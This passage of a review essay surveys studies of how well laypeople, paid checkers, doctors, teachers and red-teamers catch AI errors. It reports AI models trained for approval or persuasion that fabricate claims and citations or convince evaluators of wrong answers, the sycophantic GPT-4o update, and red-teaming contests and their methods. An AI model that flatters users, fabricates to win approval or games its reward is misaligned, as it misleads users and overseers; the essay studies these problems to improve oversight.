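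The critique therefore weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. It weakens the finding about people much less, because the human evaluators had the whole passage on screen and a financial incentive to answer correctly, yet still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how well evaluators would have judged outputs from the repaired training.

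The programming result is also better supported. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Even so, the critics write in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined the same mechanism without human judges. Small models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, and another AI model played the juror. The prosecutors' only substantial reward was for moving the juror towards conviction. When the juror was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one to more than six per trial over 100 training steps.

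During training, the prosecutors' fabrications became more numerous but also easier to recognise. One fixed version of the model identified fabrications from later stages of training more easily than earlier ones. The models in training became worse at recognising fabrications, including their own, so a persuasive falsehood need not be a deliberate lie. These results come from an experiment with a non-human juror. They support the idea that rewarding persuasion leads to false claims, but give less support to the idea that the surviving falsehoods are subtler.

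*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to ordinary training by comparing publicly available models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, scored the trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. A hurried rater who takes a long list of references as a good sign would make the same mistake. Naboulsi does not claim that rewards caused the increase, since models that have simply learned to follow instructions will also try harder to supply references when asked.

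### Marketing professionals checking data analyses

The evaluators in the reading and programming experiments could look things up in a passage or run the code. Many office workers who ask a chatbot to analyse a spreadsheet can't do either, because they can't read the program that produced the result. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied such workers. Its participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience of programming or data science.

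In an initial survey, ten of them reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical TV company. The tasks were ones a manager might request, such as explaining sudden peaks in sales or choosing a model to predict them. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran the code, then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only the explanations. The researchers checked these against the code and corrected them where necessary, so that they described the analyses accurately even when the analyses were poor.

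The researchers used flaws that the model had produced itself instead of planting them. They identified at least one in each analysis and added those that participants found. The reference answers therefore depend on the researchers' opinion of what a good analysis should contain.

Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants suspicious. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the methods in their own words before listing shortcomings. The three best performers received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

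Participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws. Many were noticed by only one person, and every participant missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Of the flaws people did report, 72.2% involved data science, 33.3% involved marketing and 40.7% needed neither kind of knowledge, with some overlap between categories. The paper counts 79 reported flaws, but the percentages fit a total of 54, with 79 category labels between them. A total of 54 would be about five flaws per person across eight analyses.

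These percentages describe the flaws people found, not the share of all flaws they caught. They don't establish that marketers are better at spotting technical problems than marketing ones, because we don't know how many flaws of each type there were to find. The figures do show that people without technical training can sometimes make valid technical criticisms. Some of their other criticisms were mistaken. For example, one participant wanted more data for testing the model than for training it. The paper gives no false alarm rate, so the effect of these mistakes is unknown.

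Five of the ten participants caught a flaw in how the AI tested prices. The task was to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. People could notice this by comparing the request with the answer, without knowing any statistics.

In a similar task, every participant missed a flaw in the AI's analysis. The task was to find the levels of advertising, pricing and other factors that would maximise sales, "within reasonable ranges", and the AI considered only levels that the company had already tried. A marketing professional knows that a company that wants to sell more might well spend more on advertising than ever before. But nothing in the explanation was visibly wrong, so to notice the problem, participants had to think of an option that the AI had left out. They may also have thought that past levels were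 a reasonable range, which is a defensible reading of the task.

Other omissions were just as hard to notice. Nobody named the variables the AI should have added to help predict sales, and most participants did not object when it explained peaks in sales without considering the season.

Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to find in the prose, or that people couldn't imagine alternatives to them. They tested two other presentations with 18 more participants. One split the analysis into separate steps. The other also gave two alternatives to each decision, such as a different way of measuring the model's errors.

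Eight of nine people caught the pricing flaw when they saw separate steps, but only four of nine did when they also saw alternatives. The alternatives were often too technical to evaluate and may have distracted people from a simple mistake. Yet on four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Perhaps seeing that the AI could have done something else made people think harder. Each version had only nine people, so a few individuals could account for any of these differences.

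### Effort, time and knowledge

Both studies show that people miss errors even when they are paid to find them, but neither had an unpaid group, so they can't show how much the money helped. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomised the payment. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and included the kinds of error that language models make. The reference answers came from specialists' labels.

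Half of the crowdworkers learned that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of their £1.95 pay. The offer did not improve their accuracy, but it was worth less than 8 pence per person on average, so a larger or more certain bonus might have worked. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that a bonus for correct ratings did not raise raters' overall accuracy or reduce their over-reliance on AI help, although it cites earlier research in which larger payments did reduce over-reliance.

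Payment did help in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where people could do better by consulting the AI less and answering for themselves. A checker who has to judge the AI's output can't do that, so more effort helps only if there is more they know how to do.

When Beck and colleagues required people to supply the correct figure for every error they flagged, people flagged less, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without). The extra work raised their threshold for flagging. A rating form that asks for a written reason only when the rater objects may have the same effect.

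People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. They were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours people who flag more figures. Seeing errors early did not make people more vigilant, as crowdworkers whose first three figures were all wrong did no better afterwards than those whose first three were all correct.

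Lack of time probably explains much of the failure on the reading questions. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the evaluators had only three minutes. They had time to search it for a quotation but not to follow the story. The readers who supplied the reference answers could take as long as they liked and needed no special training, though they also saw no misleading argument. Wen and colleagues did not test the effect of time directly by giving some evaluators three minutes and others thirty.

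Time seems to matter less in short tasks. Among Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, they found that slower workers missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. The researchers did not set how long people took in either analysis, and someone may be slow because they are careful or because they are confused.

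The clearest evidence that knowledge matters comes from the emissions task, where poor understanding led people both to miss errors and to reject a correct figure. With the same pay and as much time as they wanted, the same people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, even though every screen showed a summary of those rules. In another table, only 21% accepted a correct figure that they could verify only if they knew there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

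Knowing the relevant facts is not always enough. The marketing professionals knew that holidays affect sales, but most didn't think of this while reading about statistical methods they had never used. The students could program, but a few simple tests could not expose a program that failed only on harder cases. More time would probably help most with the long stories, because the evidence was in the text but evaluators couldn't get through it. It would help the students if they spent it on harder tests. The marketing professionals would have needed a prompt to ask what the analysis had left out, and the mixed results with alternatives suggest that such prompts are hard to write.

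## Whether professionals notice what laypeople miss

Specialists can catch errors that laypeople miss for lack of knowledge, but only if they both recognise the error and act on what they know. Studies of doctors, teachers and AI testers suggest that many recognise errors, but that some give up a correct judgement when an AI contradicts it.

### Medical answers judged by the public and by doctors

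In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 people without medical expertise to judge answers to medical questions. The 150 questions came from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public. The researchers collected a doctor's answer to each question and generated another with OpenAI's GPT-3, now a very old model. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as accurate if nobody chose no and at most two chose maybe, and 56% of the AI answers met this standard.

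From these, the researchers assembled 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 doctors' answers. Each participant read ten of them. One group of about 100 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and was right only about half the time. A second group, of 96 people, did not know that the sources differed. They judged whether each answer was valid and rated it in other ways from 1 to 5, imagining they were the patient.

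| | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. They rated accurate AI answers significantly higher than doctors' for validity, trust and completeness. Differences in their willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance, so they seemed about as ready to act on inaccurate AI advice as on a doctor's.

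People called 13% of the inaccurate AI answers invalid, and 5% of the accurate ones. Counting those judgments as flags gives a d′ of about 0.5, which is poor, though slightly better than the 0.3 for readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

Some answers in the inaccurate group weren't clearly wrong, because one yes and three maybes could put an answer there. The 87% figure therefore isn't necessarily the share of errors that laypeople missed. The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison. Many read like hurried forum posts, with broken sentences and spelling mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's.

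Physicians' ratings seemed to depend on whether they knew the source. Three of the four who had sorted the AI answers also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which were which. They gave the AI answers significantly lower scores for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing who had written them, and found no significant difference. Shekar and colleagues see this as evidence of bias against AI. It may be, but the two groups were different people, and the three who knew the source may have been stricter about the kinds of fault AI answers tend to have.

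MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, later published in *NEJM AI*, states in its abstract that experts found AI answers more thorough and accurate than doctors' answers. The detailed results don't support this. The physicians saw no significant difference between the two when they didn't know the source, and preferred the doctors' answers when they did.

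The four physicians who sorted the AI answers knew that an AI had written them, so bias may have led them to class some sound answers as inaccurate. That would also affect the laypeople's results, since a layperson who accepted one of those answers would have been right. The study can't measure how many errors doctors catch, because the doctors' own verdicts served as the reference answers.

### Faults that a patient has no way of noticing

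For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in late 2024. They asked each one 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Fifteen licensed physicians reviewed the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell below the standard of a qualified specialist's written reply, and as unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient.

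The physicians found problems in 21.6% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama 3.1. They considered between 5% (Claude) and 13.5% (GPT-4o) of answers unsafe. Current models may well do better.

Poor writing, the fault patients are best able to notice, was the least common. The most common was failing to ask about the patient's history when the right advice depended on it. Each chatbot left out important information in 18% to 22% of its answers.

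One question was what to do if a child swallows a penny. GPT-4o advised the parent to stay calm, watch the child and call a paediatrician, but did not advise checking that the object really was a penny. A button battery is easy to mistake for a coin, and doctors have to remove it urgently. When asked about sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o accepted the patient's diagnosis and did not mention that back pain can be a sign of premature labour. Every sentence in an answer like this can be true, so a patient could look them all up without discovering what was left out.

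Sometimes a patient has a relevant fact but doesn't know that it matters. Gemini suggested potassium-rich foods to lower blood pressure, which can be dangerous for someone with chronic kidney disease. Patients usually know if they have kidney disease but may not know that it makes potassium risky, while a doctor would know the risk and ask about the disease.

Virk and Liu's marketing professionals also had relevant knowledge but mostly failed to notice what the AI had left out of its data analyses. The physicians may have noticed omissions because asking patients questions is part of their daily work. The review form may also have helped, since it listed missing questions and missing information as faults, with examples of each. Draelos and colleagues did not give the form to laypeople, so it is unclear how much of the physicians' success came from their training.

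The exact percentages are also uncertain. Only one physician reviewed the answers to each question, and physicians often disagree about such answers. The physicians knew that chatbots had written all the answers, and may have judged them more harshly as a result. The researchers had no comparable figures for doctors' own written replies.

### Wrong advice given to laypeople, students and doctors

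*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested laypeople and doctors on wrong AI advice. The 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 skin photos showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten photos and wrong on two. Some people saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photos or a written explanation from a language model.

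When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with a written one. Written explanations also helped them most when the AI was right (by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 without one). As in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations seemed to make people trust the AI more without helping them tell when it was wrong.

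Wrong advice barely affected the accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians, but their accuracy was already low. They had to name the disease in each photo, with hundreds to choose from, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The laypeople chose between two options and started at 69.7%, so their accuracy had more room to fall.

The 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians offer a fairer comparison. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share of them were what the researchers call deferential, meaning that they got cases right only when the AI did. This suggests that experience protects people, but the measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance, because someone who would have misdiagnosed the cases the AI got wrong even without its advice also counts as deferential.

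Xu says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. If so, doctors should lose some of their advantage when they see the AI's answer first. There is some sign of this among physicians who received written explanations. The share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when its suggestion came first. But each of the experiment's eight conditions had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is three or four people.

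Doctors' advantage may also disappear when their medical knowledge doesn't apply. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The doctors saw immediately whether each patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their classification.

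The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates. On average, doctors gave 51 for the less sensitive patients but 69.5 for the highly sensitive ones. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise it. In an earlier version of the study, anonymous internet users had also failed to learn from the evidence. Medical training apparently doesn't make people much better at noticing that results contradict a label.

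### Giving up a right answer

Researchers can separate knowledge from the willingness to use it by recording people's answers before showing them the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an AI system's answer with excerpts from medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer.

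The AI raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These physicians had just chosen the right answer, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain this. Some may have guessed, though, and anyone who was unsure may have been more willing to believe that a source supported the AI. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomise which answers had convincing sources, so they can't show that the sources themselves changed people's minds.

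Seeing the AI's answer led the physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones, so they would have been less accurate overall if they had refused to change their minds. Specialists can also trust an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with them.

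Teaching doctors about AI does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan whose participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. The doctors were therefore still vulnerable to AI errors after the course, though the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

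### Teachers correcting marks that were obviously wrong

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a task that required almost no specialist knowledge. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the suggestion too harsh (the fair mark was 8), and the rest saw only one, which made it too lenient (the fair mark was 2). The researchers randomly told each teacher that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

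The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how far, on average, these were from the fair mark. A teacher who left the suggested mark unchanged would have been 3 points off.

| | "From a colleague" | "From an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed the marks came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that this made the gap 22% larger, based on an estimated difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The AI label made no significant difference for lenient marks. A combined analysis also found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

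The AI label accounts for only a small part of the error that teachers left uncorrected. Even when they thought a colleague had suggested the mark, their final marks were 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair one. They may have stayed close to the suggested mark, given credit for effort or been reluctant to overrule someone. They also had no financial reason to be accurate, since the researchers donated €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, whatever marks the teacher gave.

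Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people defer to an AI only when it is strict because they interpret strictness as competence. The teachers' ratings only partly support this. They rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

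The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology, but not on their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues warn that these differences are uncertain. If they are real, choosing reviewers for their qualifications or confidence with technology could make the label's effect stronger.

Every teacher had a list of correct answers, which was enough to work out the fair mark, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the label's effect. But the experiment included no laypeople, so it doesn't show whether teachers defer to AI more or less than other people would.

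### Expert doubts about a ChatGPT update

Specialists who voice concerns can still be overruled. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it more sycophantic, or overly eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

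Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results with the existing version's. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to it, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after the rollout started, and later described the release as "the wrong call".

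Users' approval was a poor test for this fault because people often like replies that agree with them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. Wen and colleagues found that similar training for approval made wrong answers more convincing.

The testers did better than the A/B tests, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and the specialist red-teamers who examined its most advanced models looked mainly for other dangers.

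Ordinary users also helped reveal the problem once the update was public. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company does not say how much of the evidence came from users, so the episode can't show that experts detect sycophancy better than the public does.

OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. Without that false alarm rate, it is hard to judge how much to trust a tester's sense that something is "off".

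## Crowdworkers, contest entrants and specialists searching for harmful outputs

The readers, paid checkers and professionals described so far judged outputs they were given. Red-teamers have to provoke a failure before they can notice it, and they rarely find failures where they don't look. OpenAI's specialist red-teamers, for instance, looked mainly for dangers other than sycophancy. Crowdworkers, hackers, members of the public and specialists have all done this work and found real failures. It is much less clear how many failures they provoked without noticing, because in most exercises the organizers count successes and give little attention to the other conversations.

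### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe one of the first large exercises of this kind, which they ran at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, while Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. About two-thirds of the 115 workers who filled in a survey had a college degree, twice the national share.

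Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". The researchers suggested some topics and asked workers to stick to one topic per conversation and write down their plan beforehand, but otherwise let them choose their method. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately didn't define "harmful". At the end, the worker rated their success at getting the assistant to say something bad, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

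The assistants were research models from before ChatGPT, in three sizes and with different safety measures. Workers didn't know which one they were talking to. They made 38,961 attempts and reported succeeding about 35% of the time. Their ratings clustered at 0 and 4, with more at 0.

About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attempts. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies, according to an automatic harm score. When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for both differences, their main conclusions about the models didn't change. But the adjustment can't add topics that the most active workers never thought of. Paying by the set also rewarded speed, and some workers made many near-identical attempts by putting new words into a single template, so the collection contains far fewer ideas than attempts.

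### What the crowdworkers tried and what they could judge

Reviewers later labelled 1,000 of the conversations by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Most people can recognise a slur or a threat without training, so workers could usually tell whether these attempts had worked.

Judging other attempts required specialist knowledge. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs, and the researchers weren't sure that they knew enough to evaluate the replies. In another 916 attempts, workers tried to get the assistant to reveal personal information. The researchers found that some of the addresses it gave appeared to be invented, and they had trouble verifying other details, such as social security numbers. A worker who couldn't check an address would probably have counted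 it as a leak.

No crowdworker seems to have tried to get harmful code, although the models' training data included programs. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that experts in other fields might have tried this. The researchers could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but they kept these open to encourage creativity. Anthropic staff, testing the models informally, found successful types of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. This doesn't show that staff would have done better at the crowdworkers' task, since they knew the models well and weren't working through paid sets of five conversations.

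### How far people agreed that an attempt had worked

To find out whether other people would agree with the workers' ratings, the researchers had three Upwork freelancers rate each of the 1,000 conversations on the same scale from 0 to 4. Agreement among the original worker and the three reviewers was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32. This is partly because Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the ratings, so a 3 and a 4 count as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4.

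When the researchers reduced the ratings to a yes-or-no verdict, counting 3 and 4 as success, kappa rose to 0.49. If about 35% of these verdicts were "success", as in the workers' own ratings, two people would agree about 55% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they actually agreed about 77% of the time. They would therefore disagree on whether the attack had worked in almost a quarter of conversations.

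Agreement was slightly higher when the original worker was excluded, at 0.55 for yes-or-no verdicts. Workers knew what they had been trying to get, so they may have judged replies by whether they fitted that plan, counting a mild reply as a success or a bad one as a failure. The researchers did not test this explanation. They also had no specialist verdicts to compare against, so they could measure disagreement but not determine who was right.

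One of the study's main results, on whether larger models were harder to attack, depended on how the researchers measured success. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger according to an automatic harm score, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of model size. The score came from an AI model trained on the workers' choices between pairs of replies, so both results rest on crowdworkers' judgements. Perhaps workers were better at comparing two replies than at rating a whole conversation. They may also have lowered their standards when the assistant was well behaved, and rated a small slip as a success.

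### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

Crowdworkers tested Anthropic's models in private. In August 2023, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence held a public contest, with White House backing, at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Participants could test models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. CyberScoop reported that the companies were struggling to test at this scale and to recruit a diverse group of testers on their own.

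The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants over two and a half days, including 220 students whom SeedAI flew in. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, and seven judges scored the results. The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

Some tasks involved security, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others involved bias or false information, such as getting it to invent a US law. The rules often made failures easy to recognise. For several tasks, contestants had to be able to verify the error on Wikipedia. For another, they had to get the model to assert that a made-up landmark existed. Contestants already knew the landmark wasn't real, but an ordinary reader who comes across the same claim may have no reason to doubt it. The contest therefore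 shows that people can provoke factual errors, but it is weak evidence of how often they would notice one in everyday use.

Contestants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them as successes. Judges accepted 2,702 of those, or 42%. (The slides give 45%, which doesn't match their own counts.) Judges therefore disagreed with more than half of these claims of success, though contestants may have submitted some conversations they doubted in the hope of getting points.

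The 42% is the share of flags that were right, not the share of failures that contestants caught. Contestants never submitted the other 11,085 conversations, and nobody has reported how many of those contained failures they overlooked. Judges accepted 58 of the three winners' 72 submissions, or 81%. The winners were chosen for having many accepted submissions, so luck may have contributed, but they were probably also better at recognising what would convince a judge.

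Contestants could choose their tasks, and some tasks drew far more conversations than others. There were 2,350 conversations for the credit card task and 1,668 for bad arithmetic, but only 414 for harmful behaviour that appeared in another language but not in English, and 275 for false information on citizens' rights. These counts reflect which tasks contestants found appealing or expected to earn points from, so they don't show which failures are most important or most common.

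The organisers' report found that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to push into inaccuracies, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. In the report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers conclude that the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use, so people may accidentally lead a chatbot to tell them what they want to hear. They also warn that the eight systems were difficult to compare, because some had little safety training while others had extra safeguards.

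### Evidence of a pattern: DEF CON 2024

In 2023, entrants could earn points for a single bad reply. The next year's event was "less flashy and more procedural", according to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Entrants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to show that it didn't behave as documented. If the documented refusal rate for a certain kind of request was at least 95%, an entrant had to show that the actual rate was lower, which one bad reply couldn't do.

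*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. In two days, 495 participants wrote 200 reports and won $7,400 of a possible $10,000. The judges, who included researchers in AI safety, computer security and law, asked whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the entrant had shown one example of a known type of failure instead of a systematic flaw. These entrants had often provoked and noticed a genuine failure, but they hadn't shown how far the problem extended, which takes repeated tests and some statistics. The judges' spot checks also found a more basic fault in a few reports, where the entrant's argument didn't match the data.

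On the first day, the judges introduced $50 prizes for interesting single failures and $500 prizes for systematic ones, but entrants submitted so many single jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. One security engineer found this frustrating at first, but after several conversations with the judges he learned to collect broader evidence and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 prizes. If so, small rewards and feedback can help someone who finds many single failures learn to write good reports within two days, though this is only one person.

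The winner of the prize for best single submission, who wrote about the event for CSET, found that OLMo gave incorrect legal advice. The winner first tested the model on common misunderstandings of the law, but had to read every reply closely to see whether it was correct. Asking about laws that didn't exist was easier, since any summary of them had to be invented. This method works well for a non-expert, but it finds only invented laws, not subtle mistakes about real ones. The judges wanted 20 examples instead of the original eight, and the developers then added a warning to the documentation. The winner concluded that safety tests need subject experts, such as lawyers, to identify what could go wrong.

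The judges also lacked the knowledge to grade some reports on their own. They had trouble with outputs in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day they accepted only reports in English. They consulted legal specialists about some reports, and had to find out whether a particular chemical formula was for a dangerous or illegal substance. McGregor and colleagues believe the judges managed to assess everything partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and mostly tried to get past the safeguards. They expect a wider public to report more varied problems, some of which only highly specialised judges could assess.

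During the event, the model's safety filter was found to be more permissive than intended. This made jailbreaks easier, so part of the entrants' success was due to a mistake in the set-up.

### Opening the search to the public and to experts on culture

Security engineers are non-experts in law and medicine, but they have far more practice than most people at making systems fail. Other events have tried to recruit a wider range of people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a late 2024 pilot by Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST. Any adult living in the United States could enter the online qualifying round. Volunteers are still likely to be more interested in AI than the average person.

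The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a challenge with separate rounds for experts and the public. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies came from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias. In December, more than 300 people from seven countries took part online. The summary gives no separate results for the public round, so it can't be used to compare lay and expert testers.

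Before the event, the experts helped decide what to look for by identifying the three kinds of bias that most concerned people in each country. They then wrote prompts as an ordinary user would, without trying to trick the model. In half a day they recorded 1,335 successes, 86% of which took only one message. IMDA concludes that cultural bias is not uncommon in everyday use. It also stresses that annotators need training and a guide to borderline cases that reflects what people in each country consider harmful.

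Regional languages accounted for 69% of the successes and English for 31%. IMDA sees this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in the regional languages, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills also influenced the result. If the testers wrote more prompts in regional languages than in English, they would have found more bias there even if the models behaved equally well in both.

The category "expert" was also broad. The six participants from Japan came from two universities, the Japan AI Safety Institute and two other AI organisations, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). Some of them may have known more about AI than about cultural studies. A later event, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had over 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether AI applications leaked data, so its results can't be compared with those on bias.

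### Specialists at OpenAI and Microsoft

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI chooses outside testers to suit the risks it is worried about. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the danger that a model might act autonomously or seek power, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. Scientists tested how well the o1 models could develop procedures for biological experiments, something few crowdworkers could have judged.

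The testers usually record their prompt, the model's reply, the type of problem, its severity and how they judged it. OpenAI then works out whether each example breaks an existing policy or requires a new one. These records contain much more information than a crowdworker's rating from 0 to 4. They help OpenAI build automatic tests that it can repeat on later models, and they allow someone else to check the tester's reasoning.

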